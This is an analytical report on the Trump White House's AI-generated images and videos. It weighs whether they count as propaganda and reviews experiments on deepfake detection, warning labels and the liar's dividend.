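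David Lapan, the first Homeland Security press secretary in Trump's first term and a longtime critic of the administration, said his office kept its accounts of law enforcement clinical because anything more heated could turn people against the agents. "We were supposed to present the facts," he said. UnHerd (2025) made a related complaint, that White House posts seemed to come from right-wing influencers and not from "people who are actually in charge of running the country".

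McLaughlin's answer, that the old communications were irrelevant, does not address Lapan's worry about safety. Jackson responded to the same Washington Post investigation that the team was getting information to the public and "that's a good thing". Lapan objected to treating matters of life and death as jokes, and Jackson's answer would better fit a complaint that the agencies posted too much.

### Images with no sign of a joke

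Vance's argument depends on viewers seeing the joke. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, does not think everyone will. He told Huamani that people who are always online will recognise the altered arrest photograph as a meme, but "your grandparents may see it and not understand". He said they would ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looks real. Henry considered this an advantage because it gets people talking, and he thought a fierce reaction was even better.

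Henry's defence is more candid than Vance's, but the two are incompatible. If the White House benefits partly from people believing the picture is real, it cannot also excuse the picture on the grounds that nobody would. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, objected to this kind of confusion, telling Huamani that a government has a responsibility to give out accurate information. A newspaper cartoonist has no such duty, which is another reason Scheirer's comparison fits the cartoons better than the photograph.

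Calling a post a joke is also easy after the fact. The videos "make a splash", Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers University told Tuquero, and if anyone asks, the president can say that they were "simply a joke, parody, or satire". The excuse may still be true in some cases, and Trump probably did find the sombreros funny. But a viewer can check a post for a joke, and neither the medbed report nor the Labor Department's welder contains one. Leavitt explained the medbed post by saying that Trump likes to share memes, but she did not say what the joke was.

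By the autumn of 2025, the White House was using the word "meme" for videos that were not jokes and mostly did not involve AI. A Washington Post investigation found at least six Homeland Security videos from the previous three months that misrepresented where or when their scenes took place, according to Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’*. One was an August montage about the department's success in securing Washington, D.C. The White House defended the department's messaging as "banger memes", but viewers cannot recognize footage from the wrong place as a joke.

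## The case that the posts are propaganda

Scholars usually define propaganda by its purpose, manipulating people for political ends, so a post can be a joke and still be propaganda. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy programme MediaWise, said AI had created "a propaganda machine on steroids" whose output is "not designed to deceive the viewer" but to push a political message. Index on Censorship applied his remark to the administration's posts.

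Critics who call the posts propaganda make at least five claims. They say the posts glorify Trump and demonise his opponents, present false claims as entertainment, use racial stereotypes, carry an authority that a private joke lacks because they come from government accounts, and let officials make a claim and then disown it as a joke. Any of these can be true of a post without the others. The picture of Trump as pope, for example, flatters him but makes no factual claim. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong misrepresented a real event and did not show Trump.

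### What slopaganda means

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the title word for this kind of propaganda by combining "slop" and "propaganda". They define it as "unwanted AI-generated content that is spread in order to manipulate beliefs" for political ends. In their view, propaganda need not be false. A news site can mislead with accurate stories, for example by labelling crimes by Black people "Black crime" and crimes by white people simply "crime".

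They argue that AI adds scale, speed and tailoring to older propaganda. One person can now produce a great deal of material cheaply, and social networks spread it within hours. Tailoring is the biggest change. Newspaper readers all see the same page, but an AI tool can use data on people's location, personality or habits to write a different version for each audience. They say more research is needed, but they think volume may also make propaganda more believable, because people tend to rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Refuting a fake also takes more work than making one. Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers similarly told Tuquero that deepfakes "take considerable effort to debunk".

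Trump's early AI posts do not meet this definition, as Klincewicz and colleagues said themselves. During the 2024 campaign, he posted AI images suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift had endorsed him. The researchers called this and similar posts "one-off acts" that relied on a very large audience, not on mass production and targeting. Most of the posts from the first year do not meet the definition either. One AI post a week is not mass production, and the posts were not targeted, since everyone who opened Trump's page saw the same pictures.

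Alfano and Klincewicz, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, later used a wider definition. In an April 2026 article carried by Asia Times, they wrote that propaganda can also manipulate emotions, attention and memory, and they discussed the "King Trump" jet video as slopaganda. *Slopaganda*, a 2026 slide presentation by Alfano, Klincewicz and Ebrahimi Fard, lists audience size as one of slopaganda's distinguishing features, whereas the 2025 paper stressed personalised content. The wider definition fits Trump's posts better, but it also makes slopaganda harder to distinguish from older propaganda, since state radio had a huge audience too.

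The original emphasis on volume fit better in May 2026, when Trump posted 57 AI items in three weeks. The Irish Times reported that Henry Ajder, an AI consultant, said at the time that the president had taken "a headfirst dive" into slopaganda.

### A heroic leader and criminal opponents

Henk van Ess, an expert in online research methods, sees two habits of authoritarian state media in Trump's feed: glorifying the leader as "strong, calm, historic" and presenting an enemy as "a criminal, a threat or something less than human". He called this "the Russian playbook with an American accent". Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, said the imagery extends Trump's spoken rhetoric because "it aggrandises him and it denigrates those he opposes".

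By Tuquero's count, 33 of the 36 AI posts on Truth Social either promoted Trump and his administration or degraded his opponents, which supports calling the posts propaganda. The AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested both promotes Trump and degrades an opponent.

Research on Russian memes gives van Ess's comparison some support. In *Strong men create good memes*, Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026) collected 404,013 images posted on 31 pro-Kremlin, far-right Telegram channels from the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to November 2025. They used face recognition to find pictures of five politicians, grouped similar images with software and reviewed the groups by hand. Vladimir Putin appears as a military commander, an outdoorsman and the God-Emperor from the fantasy game Warhammer 40,000. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, appears as a clown, a drug addict and a dog in human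 form. The memes portray Trump favorably, and he is the only foreign politician in the Warhammer memes.

But van Ess was talking about state media, and these memes come from far-right communities that are partly independent of the Russian state. Smirnova and Makhortykh call these communities "informal co-creators of authoritarian legitimacy". In that respect, the better American parallel is the supporters who make many of the videos, such as the Dilley Meme Team, although the president then posts the results himself. The researchers chose loyal channels and found flattery of the leader, but they had no comparison group from a democracy, so the study cannot show that such flattery is peculiar to authoritarian countries.

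Democratic politicians also use heroes and villains. Gavin Newsom's video of Trump in handcuffs casts an opponent as a criminal just as plainly. The two systems differ more in what critics can do about such pictures. Some Russian far-right communities that attacked the regime's legitimacy faced retaliation, according to Smirnova and Makhortykh. When Trump posted the picture of himself as a Jesus-like figure, an official in his administration told The Washington Post that it was "sacrilegious at best", New Lines reported, and the picture soon came down. Van Ess is right about what the images show, but the resemblance does not make the American system like the Russian one.

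### False claims in funny videos

Nora Benavidez, senior counsel at the advocacy group Free Press, told AFP that Trump "peddles disinformation on and offline". She called unregulated generative AI "the perfect tool to capture people's attention and distort reality", according to The Standard's *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals* (2025).

The first sombrero video is a good test because viewers could see at once that Hakeem Jeffries's moustache was fake and still come away believing the video's main claim, a false one about health care for immigrants. The video also showed a fake Chuck Schumer making that claim, which presented a Republican accusation as a Democratic confession.

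A post can mislead without anyone mistaking it for real footage. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who disagrees with the charge of disinformation, told AFP that he saw Trump's behaviour "more as campaigning through trolling" than as an attempt to make people believe "that these images depict reality". He is probably right about the images. Alfano and Klincewicz also wrote that nobody thinks Trump can fly an F-16 and bomb protesters with sewage, but they think such videos are meant to create associations, for example between a politician and evil.

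Some people who make political AI content openly say that they work this way. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. One Indian consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team had made a picture "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI. He said people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". This is good evidence of what such makers intend, though a consultant has an interest in saying that his methods work.

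A better reply than Tucker's is that the false claim did not depend on AI. Republicans were already making it in speeches and interviews, so a critic could object to the claim and ignore the sombrero. AI added the confession, which a speech could not have supplied. Benavidez's charge also applies to only some of the posts. The medbed report contained a false claim, but the video of Trump playing football with Cristiano Ronaldo contained none that needed correcting.

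### Racial stereotypes

The clearest case of racial stereotyping came two weeks after the first year ended, in a video that put the Obamas' faces on the bodies of apes. Global News noted that slave traders used the same comparison to dehumanise Black people and excuse violence against them. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said the clip came from "an internet meme video" modelled on *The Lion King*, with Democrats as its characters and Trump ruling the jungle. Depicting a Black couple as apes still carries that racist history, even though the other Democrats are animals too. Some Republicans joined the calls to remove the post, according to Fortune (2026).

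The sombrero video is less straightforward. Axios reported that Jeffries told Trump not to "cop out through a racist and fake AI video". JD Vance replied that he did not know what Jeffries meant by calling it racist, according to The Hill's *Vance defends AI-generated Trump videos targeting Jeffries*. Vance is partly right, since Jeffries is Black and the costume is a stereotype of Mexicans. However, the fake speech was about immigrants, and the costume mocked them as well as Jeffries.

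The White House account had already made a similar joke in July 2025. After Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, criticised immigration raids on strawberry fields in California, the White House responded with a picture that used AI to show him crying and called him "Cryin' Jimmy". Its caption suggested that the farms were growing marijuana and included the line "That ain't produce, holmes", an imitation of Mexican American slang. The Levy Armstrong photograph six months later also showed tears.

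The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised the darkening of Levy Armstrong's skin in that photograph. It compared the image to a 1994 Time cover that darkened a photograph of O.J. Simpson, and argued that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin would be to reinforce prejudice against dark-skinned people. The EFF is too confident about motive, because the software may have changed the colour without an instruction to do so, though the White House still published the result.

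Unlike the posts discussed so far, the Labor Department's posters do not mock anyone. Index on Censorship likened one of them to Soviet and Nazi propaganda, and an NPR report on Michigan Public's site described the administration's immigration posts as part of a project of "redefining who belongs in the United States". A single poster of a white man at work proves little, and no fact-checker could call it false, but a months-long campaign that shows almost nobody else presents white men as the normal American workers. The label "Black crime" similarly treats white people as the norm.

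### The authority of a government account

The day after the White House posted the altered photograph, the National Press Photographers Association said it "emphatically opposes" manipulating journalistic images in ways that mislead the public. It said such changes weaken trust in visual media, "especially when distributed by official government channels", according to PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). The EFF accused the White House of "using technology to lie to the entire world". Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that official posts give other powerful people permission to share unlabelled AI content.

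Official authority mattered in Levy Armstrong's case because the government was describing its own actions. Viewers might have asked where the tearful picture came from if a stranger had posted it, but the White House seemed to have first-hand knowledge, since federal agents had made the arrest and a cabinet member had posted a photograph of it. The EFF sees this as a reason to protect the public's right to record law enforcement, so that the government does not control the only pictures.

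The White House could answer that the association's code of ethics is for photojournalists, and that every administration chooses flattering photographs. It could also point out that, unlike covert propaganda, the posts do not hide their source. Viewers of the ICE alligators knew which department had posted them. This openness is a good defence of the alligators but not of the photograph, because knowing who posted a picture does not tell a viewer that someone has altered it.

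In interviews from India, Daepp and colleagues found that creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits or damage to their reputations. That makes the missing label more striking, since the White House has far more authority to lend to a fake than those creators had.

### Making a claim and disowning it

Vance's defence of the sombreros seems to fit Ognyanova's charge that the president can pass a post off as a joke if anyone asks. When a reporter asked how the videos squared with negotiating in good faith, Vance said, "The president's joking and we're having a good time." He added that one could do both, and that the videos made fun of Democratic positions he considered absurd, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s AI videos of top Democrat were a joke, not racist* (2025). At the same news conference, he promised Jeffries that the memes would stop if Jeffries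 helped reopen the government.

A cartoonist can say that a drawing is both funny and true, though, and a speaker can call a picture a joke without disowning its claim. Republicans and Trump treated the pictures as jokes but stood by the message. Republicans did not back away from the claim about health care, and Trump repeated his accusation against Obama in person two days after posting the arrest video.

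Ognyanova's point applies better to messages that officials would not defend in plain words. Nobody at the White House said that Levy Armstrong had cried, and nobody argued that the Obamas resembled apes. Kaelan Dorr called the picture of Armstrong a meme, and Leavitt said the same of the Obama post hours before the White House disowned it. Calling the posts memes let officials defend them for a time without having to say whether the messages were true or acceptable.

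### Propaganda and vivid advocacy

The definition of propaganda as manipulation for political ends leaves open what counts as manipulation. Daepp and colleagues use a broader definition, calling any AI content that aims to shape opinion "generative propaganda". That includes a candidate's own speech dubbed into another language, which most people would call campaigning. But they also sort AI portrayals by whether they flatter or attack someone and whether the AI use is obvious or hidden. Their examples come mainly from India and Taiwan, but many of the administration's posts fit the same categories.

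| Type | Portrayal | Use of AI | Example from Trump or the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Flattering | Obvious | Trump as a Jedi knight |
| Deep roast | Mocking | Obvious | Jeffries in a sombrero |
| Auth fake | Flattering, approved by its subject | Hidden | Possibly the medbed report |
| Deep fake | Damaging | Hidden | Levy Armstrong in tears, probably made with AI |

The medbed report is an uncertain case because nobody has established whether Trump knew it was fake when he approved it. The sombrero video is also hard to classify because the moustache is obviously fake but the synthetic voice is less obviously so.

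Hidden use of AI is one good reason to call a post propaganda rather than advocacy, because viewers cannot judge a picture fairly if they do not know it was changed. But an obvious fake can still carry a false message, so it also helps to ask whether the message, put into plain words, is true. "Chipocalypse Now" was menacing, but it counts as advocacy on both tests because the picture was plainly invented and the caption openly threatened deportations. "Trump Gaza" also counts as advocacy, since it promoted a plan that the White House was willing to defend. The Levy Armstrong photograph counts as propaganda because the change was hidden, and the sombrero video because its claim about health care was false. The video of Obama's arrest is harder to classify, since the scene was obviously invented but presented an unproven accusation as if it had already led to an arrest.

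For single posts like these, a specific charge is usually more useful than the word "propaganda". A fact-checker can test a claim about health care, and anyone can compare two versions of a photograph, but an argument over the word soon becomes an argument about motives. The word is more useful for describing a pattern. One picture of Trump as a Jedi or a king matters little, but dozens of them, alongside pictures of his opponents in handcuffs, amount to a sustained effort to shape how people see him and them. Billy McLaughlin came close to conceding this when he described the White House's digital work as a tool for "shaping narratives".

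The term "slopaganda" is less useful for describing the first year, when the posts were fairly infrequent and there is no evidence that anyone tailored them to different audiences. The term also applies only to unwanted content, so it is a poor fit for a sombrero video that Truth Social users shared widely.

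## Whether viewers are misled and real evidence loses trust

Some objections to the posts are factual claims that experiments can test. Critics say the posts mislead people, perhaps even people who know they are looking at a fake, and that fakes from official accounts make real photographs and videos easier to deny. Researchers know much more about deception than about denial, and almost none of their evidence comes from Trump's own posts.

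### The questions under the Obama video

After Trump posted the AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested in July 2025, one Truth Social user replied, "Whoa.... Did this really happen?" Another asked, "Is this real footage of Obama being arrested????" The New York Times quoted both and wrote that Trump's memes and videos had "deceived some social media users".

The comments don't quite support that. Someone who asks whether footage is real has not yet decided that it is, and some of the people asking may have been joking. Comments are also a poor way to count how many people were deceived, because viewers who fully believed the video had no reason to ask about it, and neither did those who saw at once that it was fake. The newspaper mentions only "a few users", out of an unknown number who watched. So the video was not obviously fake to everyone, but the comments can't establish what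 share of viewers it confused.

Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told Huamani he thinks most viewers can't tell whether what they are watching is fake. The experiments on realistic material come fairly close to supporting him.

### How well people recognise AI images and video

In most of these experiments, people label each item in a mixture as real or AI-generated. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures in an online quiz, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, so people would probably do better on a typical sample.

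How well people spot AI imagery also depends on its subject. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58% of the AI images of everyday life but only 40% of those from a set of special scenarios. Practice with a few examples raised their recognition of AI images from 42% to 56%. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos and got 60% right. They did better on film and historical scenes than on natural environments, which they often mistook for AI.

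In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran the test whose clips most resemble political deepfakes. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 matching fakes. Each clip lasted five seconds and had no sound. People recognised 52.6% of the fakes. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other deepfake collections, which include many face swaps and altered talking faces.

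Two other 2026 studies used different material. In *Reality Perception Gap*, 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged clips from a collection built to test detectors of AI-manipulated video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* covers about 16,000 AI-generated clips and 1,800 real ones, with three reviewers per clip.

| Study | Material | AI items recognised as AI | Real items mistaken for AI |
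|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent clips of one speaker | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | AI-manipulated video | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Video of crisis events | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Images of everyday life | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Images of special scenarios | 39.6% | 20.6% |

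Shykula and colleagues found that viewers labeled 52.6% of fake clips and 24% of real clips as AI. They call the 52.6% "near chance", which slightly understates the viewers' ability, because people who were only guessing would label real and fake clips as AI equally often. The viewers still missed nearly half of the fakes.

People may do better or worse than this on their phones. Participants knew some items were fake and were looking for them, whereas someone scrolling through Truth Social usually isn't. But that person also has information the experiments removed. Anyone unsure whether Obama had been arrested could have noticed that no news organisation was reporting it.

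Software may not help much either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, scoring each by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. The detector that scored highest on an older collection, at 94.3, fell to 49.8 on the new clips, and none scored above 69.7 on them.

### Whether a label or a warning is enough

Labels slightly reduce belief in misleading AI images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

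In the first experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated reduced belief by a modest 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A label calling the image manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people reduced belief the most, by 0.34. The plain AI label had no clear effect on willingness to share the post in either experiment.

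ABC News and CNN put this kind of plain label on the sombrero footage. The label did not address the video's false claim about health care.

A fake video can also influence some people who accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and then watched a one-minute video of him. Seventy-five saw a deepfake in which he appeared to admit to taking a bribe, after a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The researchers made the deepfake by putting one actor's face on another's body. The other 100 people saw a real video in which noise from a slot machine hid the incriminating words.

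Everyone then rated Carter's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average was −0.40 for people who had not heard the confession and 0.87 for people who had heard it with a warning, a large difference of 0.96 standard deviations. Of the 75 people who were warned, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

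The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added groups that received either no warning or only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The specific warning did help.

| What people saw in the second experiment | Average guilt rating | Share who found Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
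| Video with the confession hidden | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Among 223 people in Britain, the specific warning cut the share who believed the confession from 87.5% to 56.0%.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Carter and the influencer are fictional. Participants knew almost nothing about them apart from the video, and there was no true answer to find. Some may have accepted the confession as part of the story, much as film viewers accept that the villain committed the crime. Clark and Lewandowsky say that participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but do not rule it out.

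A larger study reached a similar result with a fake witness instead of a fake confession. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched an AI-generated woman say that she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. People who received a deepfake warning thought him less guilty than people who watched the video without one, but more guilty than people who never saw the video. Some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

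Whittaker is also fictional, and people were warned only that the content was "likely to be false". A careful person could take that literally and remain slightly suspicious of him. That would explain some of the remaining effect, but probably not all of it, because so much remained after the warning.

A study in *Communication Research* found that deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they showed even when viewers suspected the videos were fake, according to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals gave some viewers false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But the videos were not consistently more effective than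 the same false story in plain text, so a false accusation can do much of its damage without AI.

### Which findings apply to which posts

The recognition experiments are almost irrelevant to obvious inventions such as the "King Trump" jet or the alligators in ICE caps, and a warning would add nothing. An obviously fake video might still influence viewers, but Clark and Lewandowsky measured belief in a particular accusation, and the jet video does not really contain one. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to ask viewers how they felt about the protesters before and after watching it.

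A funny fake may still be harmful. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* reports that funny deepfakes can reduce people's belief in misinformation, so others could presumably increase it.

The fake Chuck Schumer voice in the first sombrero video is the closest match to the John Carter experiments, because Schumer also appears to confess. A viewer could know that the voice was synthetic and still become a little more convinced that Democrats were offering immigrants free health care to win votes. But the effect is probably smaller than for Carter, because most people who follow politics already have an opinion of Schumer. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a fake contradicts what people know about a familiar person.

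It is harder to tell whether the video of Obama's arrest misled viewers. Plenty of them must have known that FBI agents had not handcuffed him in the Oval Office, but some may still have concluded that he belonged in prison. An arrest is weaker evidence of guilt than a confession, though. Trump also accused Obama of treason in person two days later, so even a survey taken that week could not have separated the effect of the video from that of the speech.

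The recognition results apply best to realistic fakes such as the medbed report and the Labor Department's AI-generated welder. They probably also apply to the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, but none of the studies cited here tested a real still photograph in which only a face had been changed. *Reality Perception Gap* came closest, but it used video. People may do worse on a photograph like Armstrong's because everything except the face is genuine.

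### The bag thrown from a White House window

On 1 September 2025, a video on the Instagram account "Washingtonianprobs" showed a person in white trousers putting a foot out onto a second-floor White House windowsill and dropping what looked like a black plastic bag. Later someone threw out something long and white. People made jokes about White House security and speculated about what was in the bag. Trump had spent the day, the Labor Day holiday, at his golf club in Virginia, according to Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*

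A White House official told Bennett, "It was a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone." That explanation makes sense only if the video was real.

Hours later, reporters asked Trump about the video in the Oval Office, and he said it was "probably AI-generated". He argued that the windows were bulletproof, sealed shut and about 600 pounds each. Fox News reporter Peter Doocy then showed him the video on a phone, but Trump did not change his mind. Trump also complained that people use AI to create fake videos, and said that in a really bad situation he might "have to just blame AI", according to Newsday (2025). The White House did not respond when asked why the two accounts differed.

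Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, examined the video and found no sign that AI had made it. The shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent, and the flags moved naturally. He also found no watermark, though that alone proves little.

Trump may have believed what he said. Michelle Obama had also complained, in a 2015 television interview, that the White House windows did not open. He also had no obvious reason to cover anything up, since his own staff had already given a harmless explanation. His remark about blaming AI sounds like a joke, but it accurately describes a tactic that had worried researchers for years.

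Trump seemed well aware that AI can fool people. Tuquero reported that, after the comment about blaming AI, Trump told reporters about an AI-generated video that showed him growing from a baby into an adult, and called it "a little bit scary". Trump's account had shared such a video on 4 July.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the benefit a person gets by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This claim becomes more believable as people learn that convincing fakes exist, and it can help even a politician who never makes one.

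*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether the excuse works, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In most of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely called the story fake.

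The researchers wrote two versions of the false claim. One carried the message that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents and asked supporters to rally round.

When the story was in text, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21, averaged across the experiments. In the first experiment, about 44% of the people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician. A false claim that the story was fake cut that share to between 32% and 34%. The claim worked on supporters of the politician's own party, independents and even supporters of the other party.

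The excuse mostly failed against video. The appeal to uncertainty did not help in either video experiment. The attack on opponents had no effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes by then, or that the election that month had made them more partisan. They had expected video to be harder to deny, since people tend to trust what they see and hear. But some of the difference between video and text may come from the wording, because the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bigger claim than calling a written story untrue.

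The last of those experiments took place when AI tools still produced obvious fakes, and people who know what video generators can do in 2026 may accept the excuse more readily.

A newer experiment suggests the same. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes a study of 182 people in Germany in early 2024. They watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and were told of an online claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

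That is a big gap, but an apology admits the offence, so the comparison combines the benefit of lying with the harm of confessing. Schiff and colleagues compared their video claims with silence, which makes a benefit from lying harder to show. Grohmann and colleagues also used a small sample, mostly students, who judged foreign politicians they had probably never heard of. Their most useful result may be that people who read the lie were more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

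Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment was about warnings, but it gives another reason to think that people will doubt real video. Some participants saw the real recording of Carter's confession. Without a warning, 90% found him guilty because of what he said in it. When a notice falsely called the recording a deepfake, the share fell to 66%, though most still relied on it. The groups were small, at just under 40 people each, and the notice seemed to come from a social media platform, not from Carter.

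Trump's explanation for the window video was closer to the appeal to uncertainty than to the attack on opponents. Schiff and colleagues' results suggest it gained him little, because people could watch the video themselves. The excuse would work better for something known only from a written report or an anonymous account.

It is also unclear how much AI helps politicians deny true stories, which they could do long before anyone could generate a video. In one of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of fake news with a plain denial that did not mention fakery. The claim of fake news worked slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

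### Trust in the government's own pictures

Posting fakes from official accounts could make the problem worse by making people doubt genuine pictures in general, which would help anyone who wants to deny what a real picture shows. It could also make people doubt the government's own genuine pictures, including ones the public needs to believe, such as a photograph of storm damage or of a wanted man.

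Michael Spikes, the Northwestern news literacy researcher, told Huamani that the government is "eroding the trust" people should have in it by making and sharing such content. This is a plausible expert judgement, but none of the studies cited here tested whether official AI imagery changes people's trust in genuine government pictures.

The closest evidence is about general doubt, and it is mixed. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for Carter's real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not make people more likely to call the video a fake. A steady flow of AI posts from the White House might act as a similar reminder. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, people warned about the deepfake also had less trust in the voiceover that introduced it. But Schiff and colleagues found that a false claim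 of fakery did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no drop compared with an apology. Both teams tested a single lie, though, and asked about trust in the media, not the government.

Official fakes could arguably shrink the liar's dividend for the people who post them. Someone who remembers the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong might be more suspicious the next time the White House calls a real video fake. Others might instead conclude that everyone fakes things and nobody can know what is real. Existing experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

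A researcher could find out by randomly dividing American adults into four groups and showing each group a different set of posts over several weeks:

- ordinary government photographs
- obvious AI cartoons from the White House account
- realistic altered photographs from the White House account, each followed by the original so that people learn of the change
- the same altered photographs and originals from a private supporter's account

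Afterwards, everyone would see a genuine arrest photograph from a government account and say whether they believed it. They would also watch a genuine, embarrassing video of an official, who would then say nothing, deny it without mentioning AI, or call it AI-generated. If the altered photographs damaged trust more when they came from the White House than from a supporter, the official source would explain the difference. If calling the video AI-generated worked better on people who had seen the White House's altered photographs than on people who had seen ordinary ones, the official use of altered photographs would have increased the liar's dividend.

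The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the researcher compared just two of the groups and two of the responses, and official fakes raised the dividend by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the whole dividend that Schiff and colleagues found for text. By a standard calculation, the comparison would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and about 12,500 for an increase half as large. The researcher would also have to report results separately for Trump's supporters and opponents, because opposite reactions could cancel out in the average.

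After nearly two years of such posts, many people in the group shown only ordinary photographs would already remember the sombreros or the jet, however large the sample. The experiment could therefore measure how a few more official fakes affect trust, but not the effect of the first ones.

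## Whether the posts win attention and support

Attention, approval and votes need separate evidence, because people share pictures they hate, and voters can dislike a post and still back the president who posted it. There is plenty of evidence that Trump's AI posts get attention and some good polling on a few of them, but almost no evidence on whether they affect votes.

### Attention

The first sombrero video got 19,400 reshares and the "FAFO" picture got 14,600. Both numbers are small compared with Trump's following on Truth Social, which The Irish Times put at 12.6 million in May 2026. If his following was about as large the previous autumn, the sombrero video got roughly one reshare for every 650 followers. The picture of Trump with a Nobel medal got just over 6,000 reposts.

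A White House official told NBC News that the administration's official accounts had gained more than 16 million followers across all platforms between the inauguration and September 2025, according to an Associated Press article on AM 920 The Answer's site.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Tuquero ranked the AI posts only against each other, so her numbers don't establish whether the sombrero video spread further than an ordinary written insult would have. The video also had the advantages of mocking opposition leaders two days before a shutdown and being shared by White House accounts. The 16 million may count a person once for each account they follow, and many of those people probably came for news about a new president or for arrest videos. A fair test would compare AI posts with other posts on the same subject, published at the same time of day.

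Reshare counts don't distinguish fans from critics. The Associated Press found commenters who mourned the lost dignity of the presidency and others who enjoyed their distress. "Watching the left explode over this has been a treat," one wrote. Both kinds of comment help spread a post. Evan Cornog, a political historian, said such images work because they take no effort to understand: "By the time you've seen it, you've understood it."

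The best evidence that opponents help to spread the posts is a YouGov poll of 1,091 adult citizens on 20–22 October 2025. The "King Trump" jet video was only a few days old, and 36% said they had already seen it. Only 22% of Americans follow Trump on any social network, so at least 14% of respondents had seen the video without following him. Half of Democrats had seen it, compared with 30% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to have seen the videos of Barack Obama's arrest (21% against 14%) and "Trump Gaza" (26% against 13%).

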